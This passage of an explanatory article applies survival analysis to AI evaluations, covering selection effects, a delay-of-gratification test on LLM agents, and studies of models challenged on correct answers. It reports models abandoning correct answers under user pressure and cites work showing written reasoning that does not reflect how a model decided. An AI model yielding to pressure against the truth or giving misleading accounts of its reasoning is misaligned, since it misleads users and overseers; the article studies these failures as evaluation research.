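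h̄(t) = λ / (1 + vλt)

- λ is the constant hazard rate of a case with average frailty. It is also the pooled hazard at the start.
- v is the variance of frailty across cases at the start. If v = 0, all cases are alike and the pooled hazard stays at λ.
- t is the time since the start, so λt is the cumulative hazard of an average case.

The factor 1/(1 + vλt) is the average frailty of the cases still running at time t. With λ = 0.10 per turn and v = 1, the pooled hazard falls to 0.05 by turn 10 and to 0.025 by turn 30. With v = 0.25, it falls only to 0.08 by turn 10.

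When t is large, the formula is close to 1/(vt), which doesn't contain λ. So late in a run, the pooled hazard depends almost entirely on how much the cases differed at the start.

Vaupel and Missov (2014) explain in *Unobserved population heterogeneity* that the gamma distribution is popular partly because it makes the algebra easy. But the choice of distribution affects how far the pooled hazard falls. A gamma population always includes some cases with frailty close to zero, so its pooled hazard keeps falling towards zero, whereas the hazard in the two-group example levels off at 2%.

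With v = 1, the pooled survival function is 1/(1 + λt), which is the log-logistic curve from the first section with β = 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that pooling constant hazards can produce any log-logistic curve with β ≤ 1, which matters for the time-horizon data discussed later.

### Why a rise is different

Mixing constant hazards can make the pooled hazard fall, but it can never make it rise. The reason is an equation that Vaupel and Missov give for any mixture of cases:

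change in pooled hazard = average change in individual hazards − variance of individual hazards

Both terms on the right are calculated over the cases still running at that moment. The variance term is the selection effect, because the more the remaining cases differ in hazard, the faster the riskier ones drop out relative to the rest.

In the two-group example, each hazard is 9 percentage points from the average of 11%, so the variance is 0.09², or 0.0081. The equation is for continuous time. For turns, the drop is the variance divided by the share that survives the turn. That is 0.0081 / 0.89, or 0.0091, which is exactly the drop from 11.0% to 10.1%.

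If every individual hazard is constant, the average change is zero. Variance can't be negative, so the pooled hazard must fall, or stay flat if all the cases have the same hazard. The pooled hazard can rise only if individual hazards are rising on average, which means at least some cases are getting riskier, though others may be getting safer.

In the 200 conversations from the previous section, the hazard fell until turn 4 and then rose. Selection alone could explain the fall, but the rise requires a change within conversations. Either the model had become easier to persuade by turn 6 or the sixth challenge was more persuasive.

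This argument holds only if the evaluator follows the same set of cases from the first turn and censoring doesn't depend on risk. The second condition fails when, for example, the safest borrowers refinance elsewhere and drop out of the data. Benchmarks that compare short tasks with long ones don't follow the same cases, so a rise in their pooled hazard may only mean that the longer tasks are harder per minute.

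A case's own hazard can also rise without anything wearing out. Vaupel and Yashin describe a machine that runs as long as either of its two components works. The components fail at constant rates of 0.10 and 0.05. A new machine has a spare, so its hazard starts at zero. The hazard climbs to about 0.055 as machines lose their spares, then falls back towards 0.05, because a machine that has lasted a long time is probably running on the better component. An agent that can fall back on a second method when its first one fails might have a rising hazard for the same reason.

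### Hidden rises

Mixing can also hide a rise in individual hazards. Suppose again that λ = 0.10 and v = 1, but now every case's hazard grows by about 10.5% per turn. This growth exactly offsets the selection effect, so the pooled hazard stays constant at 0.10. After ten turns, every individual hazard is 2.7 times its starting value, and no test on the pooled data could detect the increase.

A pooled hazard can be constant either because the cases are all alike and their hazards are constant, or because the cases differ and at least some of their hazards are rising. The second explanation is usually more likely, since questions and tasks are almost never equally hard. Demographers face the same problem when they study ageing. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age because they ignore differences in frailty.

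When pooling hides only part of a rise in individual hazards, the pooled hazard can take other shapes. Vaupel and Yashin show that it can follow a bathtub curve if some devices have a high constant hazard and the rest have a slowly rising one. An engineer who stopped watching early would see only the falling part, although no device became safer. They also show that if 5% of couples never divorce and the risk rises steadily for everyone else, the pooled divorce rate rises and then falls, even though no couple's risk falls.

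### Misleading comparisons

The selection effect also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose every conversation is twice as risky with model B as with model A, and frailty has a variance of 1 for both. If the pooled hazard starts at 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, then after ten turns it is 0.050 for A and 0.067 for B. The ratio has shrunk from 2 to 1.33, and it keeps moving towards 1. With enough data, the two models would fail the Schoenfeld test even though no individual hazard has changed.

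Randomising doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns half the conversations from the two-group example to a new system prompt, which halves the hazard for fragile conversations to 10% and does nothing for robust ones. At turn 1 the pooled hazard is 6.0% with the prompt and 11.0% without it. At turn 10 it is 4.5% in both groups. The prompt still halves the risk of every fragile conversation at every turn, but it also keeps more of them going, which raises the pooled hazard at later turns. An evaluator who compared only the pooled hazards could wrongly conclude that the prompt wears off. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same problem in medical trials, where a treatment that helps only frail patients seems to lose its effect.

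Survival curves are safer for this comparison. With the new prompt, 58% of conversations get through all ten turns, versus 46% without it. Since randomisation made the two groups alike at the start, that difference is a fair measure of the prompt's total effect.

### Separating selection from real change

The easiest remedy is to stratify by computing the hazard separately for groups the evaluator can identify in advance, such as questions on different subjects or agents with different personas. In the two-group example, a perfect split would give one flat hazard of 20% and another of 2%.

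But real labels are imperfect. Suppose the evaluator guesses which questions are fragile and is right 80% of the time for each kind. Between turn 1 and turn 10, the hazard falls from 16.4% to 9.1% for the questions labelled fragile and from 5.6% to 2.7% for those labelled robust. Both hazards still fall by about half, though no individual hazard has changed. If stratifying makes the fall disappear, that is good evidence that differences between cases caused it. If the fall remains, individual hazards may be falling, or the labels may have missed some of the differences between cases.

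Each stratum also has fewer failures than the pooled data, so a fall in hazard may seem to disappear only because the test has lost power. The evaluator has to define the strata without looking at the results. Putting questions into a "robust" group because they survived would guarantee a low measured hazard early on, whatever their true hazard.

Adding covariates to the logistic regression can account for several features without splitting the sample into small groups. The analyst might include the question's difficulty rating and subject alongside the turn number, then check whether turn number still predicts failure. This method relies on assumptions about how each feature affects the hazard and, like stratifying, can remove only measured differences.

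Random effects are meant to account for unmeasured differences between questions. The analyst gives each question its own unknown frailty, assumes a distribution for it, and estimates the variance v along with the hazard. But with only one conversation per question, the analyst can't distinguish a mixture from a real decline. A pooled hazard of λ/(1 + vλt) could come from cases with constant hazards and gamma frailty, or from identical cases whose hazards all fall along that curve. Both explanations predict the same number of failures at every turn, so more data of the same kind won't help. The software will still return an estimate of v, but that estimate depends largely on the assumptions.

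Covariates can help separate the two explanations if the analyst assumes proportional hazards. If a harsher style of challenge always doubles the hazard of every conversation, the analyst can infer how much frailty varies from how quickly the pooled hazard ratio drifts from 2 towards 1. Zhao credits Elbers and Ridder (1982) and Heckman and Singer (1984) with showing that this works under certain conditions. The assumption is the weak point, because the ratio would also drift towards 1 if the harsher style lost its effect over time.

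Observing the same case more than once is usually the best remedy. Proschan could separate the airplanes because each one failed repeatedly. An evaluator can separate questions in a similar way by running each one many times. In the two-group example, a fragile question would fail at each turn in about 20% of the runs that reach it, and a robust question in about 2%. If all the questions were alike and the hazard really fell, every question would show the same decline.

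Even two runs per question provide some information about whether hazards differ between questions. In the two-group example, both runs fail at turn 1 for 2.0% of questions, compared with 1.2% if every question had a hazard of 11%. Zhao uses this kind of agreement between runs to study METR's data.

Repeated runs must be independent once the question is fixed. If a server fault breaks several runs launched together, the evaluator may mistake the shared failures for a difference between questions. Rerunning mainly the questions the model failed would also make the sample unrepresentative.

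A less obvious problem is that fragility may vary between runs of the same question. A model that happens to justify its first answer badly may be easy to sway for the rest of that conversation, while the next run may start with a much better justification. The hazard pooled across runs would then fall for every question, even if it were constant within every conversation. Evaluators can check for this by saving a conversation after the first answer and continuing it many times from that point. The continuations share the same question and first answer, so differences in either can't explain a falling hazard among them.

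## Agents asked to wait for a larger reward

In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Bogdanov and colleagues gave AI agents a 20-step version of this test. At each step the agent either waits or claims one marshmallow, which earns 1 point and ends the run. Waiting through all 20 steps earns 2 points. Claiming early counts as failure, and agents that never claim are right-censored.

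Each step represents one minute and begins with a message giving the number of minutes that have passed. The agent then writes out its reasoning, can ask itself up to three questions, and ends with either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow".

The researchers varied four parts of the prompt. The prompt described the agent as a child, an adult, a senior or a person of no stated age. The agent craved sweets, liked them, felt neutral about them or had no stated taste. It either saw what other agents had done or worked alone, and it either had to use the self-questioning tool or could choose whether to. The experiment used a full factorial design, with every combination of these settings, for a total of 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 conditions. Eight models were tested, which gives 512 pairs of model and condition. The 84,540 runs average about 165 per pair.

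The statistical model is the logistic regression with a separate term for each step, plus coefficients for the condition and the AI model. Raising e to the power of one of these coefficients gives an odds ratio. For example, the odds ratio of 8.65 for child against adult personas would turn a hazard of 0.5% for an adult persona into 4.2% for a child persona.

| Setting | Compared with | Odds ratio for claiming |
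|---|---|---|
| Child | Adult | 8.65 |
| Senior | Adult | 5.60 |
| No stated age | Adult | 0.90 |
| Likes sweets | Craves sweets | 0.45 |
| Neutral | Craves sweets | 0.26 |
| No stated taste | Craves sweets | 0.24 |
| Must question itself | May question itself | 1.10 |
| Works alone | Sees other agents | 0.99 |

Only the last of these ratios is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

### Comparison with a constant hazard

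The overall survival curve drops sharply at the first step and then declines slowly. About 6.2% of agents claim at the first step, and 17.6% claim by step 20. A constant hazard would have to be 0.96% per step to produce that total, since 0.9904 to the twentieth power is 0.824. The observed hazard is more than six times that constant rate at the first step and averages about 0.68% over the other 19.

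If the hazard were constant, 1,000 agents would make about 10 claims at the first step and 166 later. At the observed rates, there would be 62 claims at the first step and 114 later.

Bogdanov and colleagues don't report a test of whether the 20 step terms are equal, but the pooled hazard is clearly not constant. Even if each of the 512 cells were only one independent observation, the excess of claims at the first step would be about 12 standard errors. The summary figures don't show whether the hazard is constant after the first step, because an average of 0.68% could include a high hazard at the second step or a rise in the late steps.

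The 17.6% appears to be an average over cells that weights each cell equally, regardless of its number of runs. Averaged this way, 17.3% of agents claim when they see others and 17.8% when they work alone, and the midpoint matches the overall figure. Of all 84,540 agents, 14,025 (16.6%) claimed, which would imply a constant hazard of 0.90%. The difference between 17.6% and 16.6% is too small to change the comparison.

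The paper also gives a median time to claiming of about 17 steps among the agents that fail, which can't be right as described. Roughly 35% of claims (6.2 out of 17.6) come at the first step, so if the median were 17, at most 15% would come at steps 2 to 16 and half would come in the last few steps. Also, the unrounded figure is 16.98, but a median of step numbers has to be a whole number or end in .5.

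This figure is more likely another average over cells. The analysts may have taken the median in each cell, counting agents that never claimed as lasting until the last step. Since the steps run from 0 to 19, a cell where most agents never claim would then have a median of 19. About one cell in ten would need a median close to zero to bring the average down to 17. If so, the figure is little help in working out when agents claim, because the typical agent never does.

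### How much of the fall comes from mixing

Because some personas are much riskier than others, selection alone could make the pooled hazard fall. As a rough estimate, if every agent had a constant hazard, age and taste changed it by the odds ratios in the table, and 17.6% of agents claimed by the end, the pooled hazard would fall from 1.1% at the first step to 0.85% at the last. This fall is small compared with the observed drop from 6.2%.

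Those ratios are averages over eight models, and personas may affect some models more than others. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports the same experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. For Gemini, the odds ratio for child against adult is 66.3. The next table shows the same calculation for Gemini, treating agents with no stated age as adults.

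| | Hazard at the first step | Average hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, observed | 6.2% | 0.68% |
| Eight models, one constant hazard | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Eight models, constant hazards mixed by persona | 1.1% | 0.96% |
| Gemini, observed | 12.5% | 0.75% |
| Gemini, one constant hazard | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini, constant hazards mixed by persona | 3.0% | 1.3% |

Even for Gemini, mixing by persona produces only a quarter of the claims seen at the first step. The two studies are probably not independent evidence, though. Both report exactly 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of Gemini claims, so the larger study seems to include the smaller one's Gemini runs.

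This calculation assumes that the effects of age and taste multiply. A child persona that also craves sweets might be far riskier than the two ratios suggest. But for any mixture of agents, if every agent's hazard were constant, some agents would need a hazard of at least 35% at every step. This is because about 35% of all claims come at the first step. When an agent's hazard is constant and high enough that it almost always claims within 20 steps, the share of its claims that come at the first step is about equal to its hazard.

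Hazards that high are possible. If about one cell in ten really has a median near zero, most agents in those cells claim almost at once. Bogdanov and colleagues also find that without the age and taste instructions, the early spike flattens and nearly 100% of agents wait to the end. The personas are clearly responsible for most of the claims, but that doesn't show that the hazard is constant within each persona. For a child who craves sweets, it could start high and then fall steeply.

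There are good reasons to expect some real decline. After the first step, an agent can see its earlier answers, and seeing that it has said "I wait" several times may make it more likely to say so again. The prompts also differ. The first begins with a statement that no time has passed, while later ones begin with a count such as "Minute 1 of 20 has passed", so the spike could be a reaction to the opening prompt. Because the script is fixed, the data can't separate the effect of being at the first step from the effect of that step's wording.

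Computing the hazard separately in each of the 512 cells would show whether it changes among agents that share a model and a persona. A cell with a constant hazard of 35% would lose 35% of its agents at the first step and 35% of those remaining at the second. If it instead lost 35% and then almost none, differences between personas couldn't explain the drop. The cells where agents work alone would give the clearest test, since agents that see each other's choices may claim together.

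### Three patterns

Bogdanov and colleagues sort the models into three groups by the shape of the hazard. In the near-flat group, the hazard stays low throughout. In the early-spike group, most of the risk falls in the first two or three minutes. In the third group, which they call bi-modal, the hazard is high at the start and rises again in minutes 14 to 19.

Group membership changes from one part of the paper to another. The second column of the table below counts the claims whose stated reasons the researchers could classify.

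| Model | Classified claims | Group in the table of language features | Group in the results text | Group elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | Near-flat | Near-flat | Near-flat |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 267 | Near-flat | Near-flat | High reliability |
| Qwen3-235B | 934 | Near-flat | None | High reliability; early spike |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4,545 | Early spike | Early spike | Early spike |
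| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,363 | Early spike | None | Early spike |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,123 | Two peaks | Two peaks | Early spike; two peaks |
| Devstral Small | 1,183 | Two peaks | Two peaks | Two peaks |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 3,350 | Context-sensitive | Early spike | None |

The text puts DeepSeek 3.1 in the early-spike group, but the table puts it in a fourth group of its own, "context-sensitive". The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both labels could be accurate, because "context-sensitive" presumably means that the risk depends heavily on the persona, and a model with that dependence can also fail early.

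The researchers may have identified the patterns by looking at the curves, which would explain these inconsistencies. They give no numerical rule for assigning a model to a group and report no test of the patterns. The regression couldn't have found the patterns because it uses one set of step terms for all eight models. On the log-odds scale, its term for each model moves the whole curve up or down by a constant amount, so a near-flat model and a model with two peaks get the same shape.

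Testing the patterns would require separate step terms for each model, which adds 7 × 19 = 133 parameters with eight models and 20 steps. A more focused test for two peaks would use new data to compare a model's hazard in minutes 14 to 19 with its hazard in the middle of the run.

The curves show that GPT-4o-mini rarely claims, but the near-flat label is also easy to misread as evidence of a constant hazard. The model has only 15 classified claims, fewer than one per step on average, which is too few to determine the hazard's shape. A hazard that falls tenfold will look flat on a chart if it stays below 0.1%.

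The two-peak pattern would be the most interesting if it holds up, because mixing alone can't produce a late rise. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small would have to become more likely to claim as the run goes on, at least in some conditions.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the patterns may not describe the systems people use now. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 3 Haiku retired on April 20, 2026, and requests to retired models fail. Bogdanov and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.5. Researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly on Claude 4.7 and later models, because Anthropic returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

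### A known last step

The agents know that the wait lasts 20 minutes and how many minutes remain. The remaining wait gets shorter while the reward for waiting stays at two marshmallows. If an agent with stable preferences thinks that reward is worth a 20-minute wait, it should be even more willing to wait when only three minutes remain. An agent with stable preferences would therefore claim the smaller reward at the first step or never.

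This account is consistent with an early spike in the hazard but not with a late rise. However, models may not weigh delay against reward as systematically as the account assumes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. Most of them, including several reasoning models, didn't respond to the delay and the size of the reward as standard theories of discounting predict.

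A known ending can change behaviour abruptly. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played ten-round games in which each player could cooperate with its partner or exploit it. Some models cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, when the partner could no longer retaliate. For those models, the hazard of first exploitation would jump in round 10, and a curve fitted to rounds 1 to 9 would not predict the jump.

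Not every model reacts this way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that smaller models behaved the same whether or not the game had a known end. A model with 32 billion parameters responded to how the game was described, contributing more to the group when the end was uncertain, but it didn't respond to its position in the game. When the last round was known, it mostly kept contributing its usual amount in that round.

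The last round of these games rewards exploitation, while the last minute of the marshmallow test rewards waiting, but both kinds of experiment measure behaviour under a particular deadline. The hazard at minute 15 of 20 may not resemble the hazard at minute 15 of 40, so extending the average of 0.68% per step to longer waits would be a guess. If the agents didn't know when the reward would come, a long wait might even be a reason to give up, because it could mean that the reward was still far off.

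The last step also has its own scoring rule, under which the researchers count an agent as having waited if it answers "I won" instead of "I wait". The rule is sensible, but it means the hazard at the last step isn't measured in quite the same way as at the others.

### The reasons agents gave

When an agent claimed, the researchers saved the reasoning it had written just before. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash to sort these texts into seven categories, and two authors checked a sample of 200. Agreement was high: Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83. Of the 14,025 texts, 13,780 fitted one of the categories.

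Impulse or craving accounts for 42.6% of the reasons in minutes 0 to 5 but 16.0% in minutes 14 to 19. By then, weighing costs against benefits accounts for 42.4% and fatigue or boredom for 19.7%. Words about duration, such as "already" and "waited", rise from 1.6 to 4.0 per 100 words, and words about desire fall from 5.0 to 2.5.

Each agent gives a reason for claiming only once, so the early and late reasons come from different agents. The shift from impulse to tiredness therefore doesn't show that individual agents start out impulsive and get tired. Child personas cite impulse in 53.8% of their claims and senior personas in 18.7%. If the child personas claim early and drop out, impulse will become less common even if no agent's reasoning changes. Age can't explain the whole shift, because even if every late claim came from a senior persona, impulse would still make up about 18.7% of late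 reasons. Differences between models could explain the rest. Impulse makes up 58.5% of the reasons from GPT-OSS-20B, while 71.9% of those from Claude 3 Haiku are about costs and benefits.

Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have probably learned how people talk about waiting, and don't believe they are really getting tired. The task also limits what an agent can plausibly write, since a complaint about a long wait would make no sense at minute 1. They say their data can't separate the effect of learned language from the effect of the task.

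Another limitation is that the researchers classified only the reasons of agents that claimed. An agent that waits may also write that it craves the marshmallow or is bored. Without the texts of agents that waited, we can't tell whether mentioning fatigue at minute 15 predicts a claim at minute 15. Texts with more reasoning words contradict themselves more often (1.9% in the top quarter, against 0.4% in the bottom quarter), but this comparison also includes only agents that claimed, so it can't show that longer reasoning makes failure more likely.

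Even a reason that predicted claiming might not have caused the agent to claim. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how it reached its decision. One check is to replace a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement probably wasn't needed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful in this respect than other models but still far from perfect. In one of the studies it reviews, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

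*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives an example of how a plausible reason can be wrong. A model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 out of 30 responses, with the stated reason that it was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 out of 30. The show was just as famous in both cases, so its position mattered far more than the stated reason suggested.

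A similar experiment could test the fatigue explanation. Researchers could save a run at minute 3, change the message to say that 17 minutes had passed, and count how many agents then claimed. If the hazard rose to its usual level for minute 17, the number in the message would be enough to produce the late rise without the intervening steps.

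## Models challenged on correct answers for eight turns

Li and colleagues studied models under pressure from a user who argues with them, which doesn't happen in the marshmallow test. They used the eight-turn conversations described in the first section. Each conversation begins with a multiple-choice question, and the first wrong answer after a correct start counts as the failure.

The questions come from MT-Consistency, a 700-question benchmark introduced in *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025). The challenges include "Are you sure?", insults, claims of expertise and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. The survival study tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B), two Llama models (3.3 70B and 4 Maverick), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1. The data cover 36,951 turns.

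An earlier version of the paper claimed "conclusive evidence that the risk of LLM failure is non-constant" and said that the risk accelerates under pressure. The claim may be true, but the paper's tests for it don't support it. Two numbers that the paper reports for a different purpose are better evidence.

### The average failure turn

Li and colleagues don't publish a life table, but they describe a risk monitor, a small statistical model that estimates the risk at each turn and raises an alert when a conversation looks likely to fail. Its results cover 140 conversations, 88 of which fail, at turn 5.7 on average.

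If the hazard were constant, it would have to be 11.6% per turn for 88 of 140 conversations to fail within eight turns, since 0.884 to the eighth power is 52/140. The average failure turn among the conversations that fail would then be

1/h − 8(1 − h)^8 / (1 − (1 − h)^8) = 8.59 − 4.73 = 3.9

The first term is the average failure turn if every conversation ran until it failed. The second corrects for stopping at turn 8, which excludes later failures. The reported average of 5.7 is almost two turns later than expected under a constant hazard. With 88 failures, the standard error is about 0.24, so the gap is nearly eight standard errors.

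A falling hazard fits even worse than a constant one. If the hazard is constant or falling, the number of failures can't increase from one turn to the next, because the risk is no higher and fewer conversations remain. The average failure turn can be at most 4.5, the midpoint of turns 1 to 8. The average of 5.7 is about five standard errors above that limit, so the hazard must rise somewhere. Differences between questions can't explain the rise, because combining questions with different constant hazards only makes the pooled hazard fall.

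Two numbers can't show where the hazard rises. The table gives two very different curves that both match the reported figures.

| Hazard | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 | Fail within eight turns | Average failure turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 63% | 3.9 |
| Weibull with k = 2.5 | 0.5% | 12% | 25% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Low until turn 5, then a jump | 4% | 4% | 23% | 63% | 5.7 |

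In the Weibull row, each extra turn of pressure makes the model more likely to give in. In the last row, the length of the conversation makes no difference until turn 6, when the risk changes. A designer who believed the Weibull row would limit the number of turns, while one who believed the last row would examine what the user said at turn 6.

The calculation also depends on what the 140 conversations are, which the paper leaves unclear. The test set is supposed to hold 20% of all conversations, which would be more than 800, given 36,951 turns and at most eight or nine per conversation. But 140 is exactly 20% of the 700 questions, which suggests that the monitor results have one case per question. The calculation holds for that sample if each case is a single conversation, but if the analysis merged several models' conversations into one case, 5.7 isn't the average failure turn of individual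 conversations.

The late average also makes early warning easy in these data. An alarm that went off at turn 1 of every conversation would catch all 88 failures an average of 4.7 turns early, with 52 false alerts. Li and colleagues say that the monitor flags most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alerts. It is useful only to the extent that it reduces false alerts without missing many failures.

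### What happened at each turn

*Firm or Fickle?*, the original benchmark paper, reports accuracy at each turn rather than failure counts. Accuracy includes questions on which a model dropped the right answer and later returned to it, so it can rise between turns, unlike a survival curve. Claude was right on 49% of questions at turn 4 and 64% at turn 5, so it must have returned to the right answer on at least 109 of the 700 questions.

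The hazard at turn 1 can still be calculated, because no conversation has had time to recover from a failure. In the paper's example, a conversation with a wrong first answer ends there, and the accuracies are shares of all 700 questions, so the drop in accuracy after the first challenge is the share of conversations that failed at turn 1. Dividing that drop by the initial accuracy gives a hazard of about 4% for GPT-4o, 8% for Qwen, 10% for Claude and 16% for Llama. These figures are rough because the initial accuracies are rounded averages over two experiments.

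Those two experiments use the same eight challenges. In one, the user repeats a single challenge for all eight turns, and the results are averaged over the eight kinds of challenge. In the other, the user goes through all eight challenges in one conversation. *Firm or Fickle?* says the order was random and varied between trials, but its accuracy tables suggest otherwise. The second column below gives the order of challenges in the one full conversation the paper prints.

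| Turn | Challenge in the printed conversation | Claude, all eight | Claude, repeated | Qwen, all eight | Qwen, repeated | Llama, all eight | Llama, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks if the model is sure | 77% | 64% | 67% | 67% | 54% | 53% |
| 2 | Says they feel misled | 66% | 63% | 66% | 68% | 52% | 54% |
| 3 | Says most people disagree | 62% | 56% | 67% | 69% | 48% | 44% |
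| 4 | Disagrees outright | 49% | 48% | 51% | 57% | 47% | 48% |
| 5 | Insults the answer | 64% | 60% | 63% | 65% | 51% | 55% |
| 6 | Suggests a wrong option | 65% | 58% | 58% | 63% | 23% | 33% |
| 7 | Pretends to agree on a wrong option | 65% | 62% | 55% | 63% | 24% | 50% |
| 8 | Claims to be an expert | 58% | 48% | 59% | 58% | 33% | 48% |

Accuracy for Claude and Qwen drops sharply at turn 4 and recovers at turn 5. Llama's drops sharply at turn 6, where it gets wrong at least 199 of the 357 questions it had right at turn 5. These swings suggest that the challenges were not in random order, since a random order would give every turn about the same mix of challenges and accuracy would change smoothly.

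The repeated-challenge columns are even stranger, because Claude does badly at turn 4, recovers, and does badly again at turn 8, although the user says the same thing every time. The dips come in the same places as in the other experiment. A likely explanation is that the columns labelled as turns in the repeated experiment are really the eight kinds of challenge, listed in the order of the printed conversation.

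The same mislabelling could in principle affect the other experiment, and then its order might have been random after all. Llama's results make this less likely. When the user goes through all eight challenges, Llama's figures stay low at turns 7 and 8, as they would if it had adopted a wrong answer at turn 6 and kept it. In the repeated experiment, where each kind of challenge has its own conversations, the last two figures are back near 50%.

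If the survival study used the same fixed order, turn number and type of challenge are completely confounded. The late failures among the 140 conversations could then be due to the wrong options suggested at turns 6 and 7, as in the "jump" row of the earlier table. The study's covariates are three measures of how the prompts change, plus prompt length, subject, difficulty and model. They don't include the type of challenge, so the published results can't separate the effect of prolonged pressure from that of a more persuasive message.

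*Firm or Fickle?* also reports the average turn at which each model's answer first changed, from 3.9 for Gemini to 6.8 for GPT-4o. These averages can't be compared directly with 5.7, because they include conversations in which the answer never changed. The paper's formula counts these conversations as turn 9, but its text counts them as −1. Counting them as turn 9 would give the 140 conversations an average of 6.9, later than any of the six models in the original benchmark. Either the newer models keep their correct answers longer or the 140 conversations are an unusual sample.

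### The statistical models and their scores

Li and colleagues fitted three kinds of survival model: the Cox model described earlier, an accelerated-failure-time (AFT) model, and a random survival forest. An AFT model assumes that covariates stretch or shrink time, so a harder question might halve every failure time. A random survival forest averages many decision trees and assumes no particular curve.

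They used two scores to compare the models. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the one that failed first had the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The integrated Brier score averages this over the eight turns. "Interactions" in the table means that the effect of a prompt change can differ between AI models.

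| Statistical model | Concordance | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox with interactions | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Weibull AFT | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| Log-normal AFT | 0.872 | 0.180 |
| Log-logistic AFT | 0.874 | 0.187 |
| Weibull AFT with interactions | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Log-normal AFT with interactions | 0.869 | 0.176 |
| Log-logistic AFT with interactions | 0.869 | 0.182 |
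| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

All nine rank the conversations about equally well, but the AFT models' Brier scores appear to be about twice as good as the Cox models'. The earlier version of the paper attributed this difference to the AFT models' ability to follow a risk that changes over time.

That explanation doesn't work, and the Cox scores are suspiciously poor. A forecast of 50% survival for every conversation at every turn gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the outcomes. The Cox models score worse than that, even though they rank 86% to 87% of pairs correctly. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated, but an error this large suggests a problem with the forecasts or the scoring.

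### Proportional hazards and constant hazards

The paper's formal evidence is the Schoenfeld residual test, which checks whether a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. Li and colleagues report one p-value for each group of covariates.

| Covariates | Cox | Cox with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the previous prompt | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Distance between the prompt and the conversation so far | 0.067 | 0.045 |
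| Total change so far | 0.156 | 0.089 |
| Interactions with the AI model | not included | 0.003 |
| Length | 0.234 | 0.187 |
| Repetition | 0.421 | 0.356 |

The evidence against proportional hazards is modest. With five tests on the basic model, a Bonferroni correction (which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests) would require a p-value below 0.01. The smallest is 0.032. In the second model, only the interactions, with a p-value of 0.003, would pass the equivalent threshold.

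Even if the violations are real, they concern the effects of covariates, not the baseline hazard. A Cox model lets the baseline hazard take any shape. The test could reject proportional hazards even when the average hazard is the same at every turn, if abrupt changes in the prompt mattered more in early turns than in later ones.

A changing hazard ratio doesn't show which hazard is changing or in what direction, so it doesn't support the claim that risk accelerates. Selection could also cause the change. If abrupt prompts quickly eliminate the fragile questions, they would seem to lose their effect over the remaining turns.

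The comparison with AFT models has a further problem, because the Weibull AFT model is itself a proportional hazards model. The paper's appendix writes the model as ln T = μ + σε, where μ depends on the covariates and ε is random. The hazard is then

h(t) = k t^(k − 1) exp(−kμ), with k = 1/σ

If a second conversation has a μ that is larger by Δ, the ratio of its hazard to the first one's is exp(−kΔ), which does not depend on time. For example, if k = 2 and the second conversation's failure times are twice as long, its hazard is a quarter of the first one's at every turn.

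Li and colleagues say that they rely on the AFT models and the forest for their main conclusions because these don't need the proportional hazards assumption. That is true of the forest and of the log-normal and log-logistic AFT models, but the Weibull AFT model does assume proportional hazards. They selected the Weibull over the other two by cross-validation, which compares models on held-out data, and it has the best Brier score in the table. Its advantage over Cox can't come from dropping the proportional hazards assumption, because both models make it.

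The fitted value of k and its confidence interval would have been much more informative, since an interval entirely above 1 would point to a rising hazard after adjusting for the covariates. The software had to estimate k to produce the forecasts, but the paper doesn't report it. Readers would also need to know how the software treated the turn numbers, because entering them as exact failure times raises the estimate of k, as in the 200-conversation example.

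### A Brier score of zero at turn 8

The earlier version of the paper gives the Brier score at each turn and treats the AFT models' near-zero scores at turn 8 as a sign that these models capture accelerating failure. The log-normal model scores 0.000 at that turn.

A score of zero means that every forecast was certain and correct. If 37% of conversations survive past turn 8, as in the monitor results, the model would have to assign survival probabilities near 100% to those conversations and near 0% to the rest. The same model scores 0.265 at turn 4, which is worse than forecasting 50% for every conversation, so perfect forecasts at turn 8 seem implausible.

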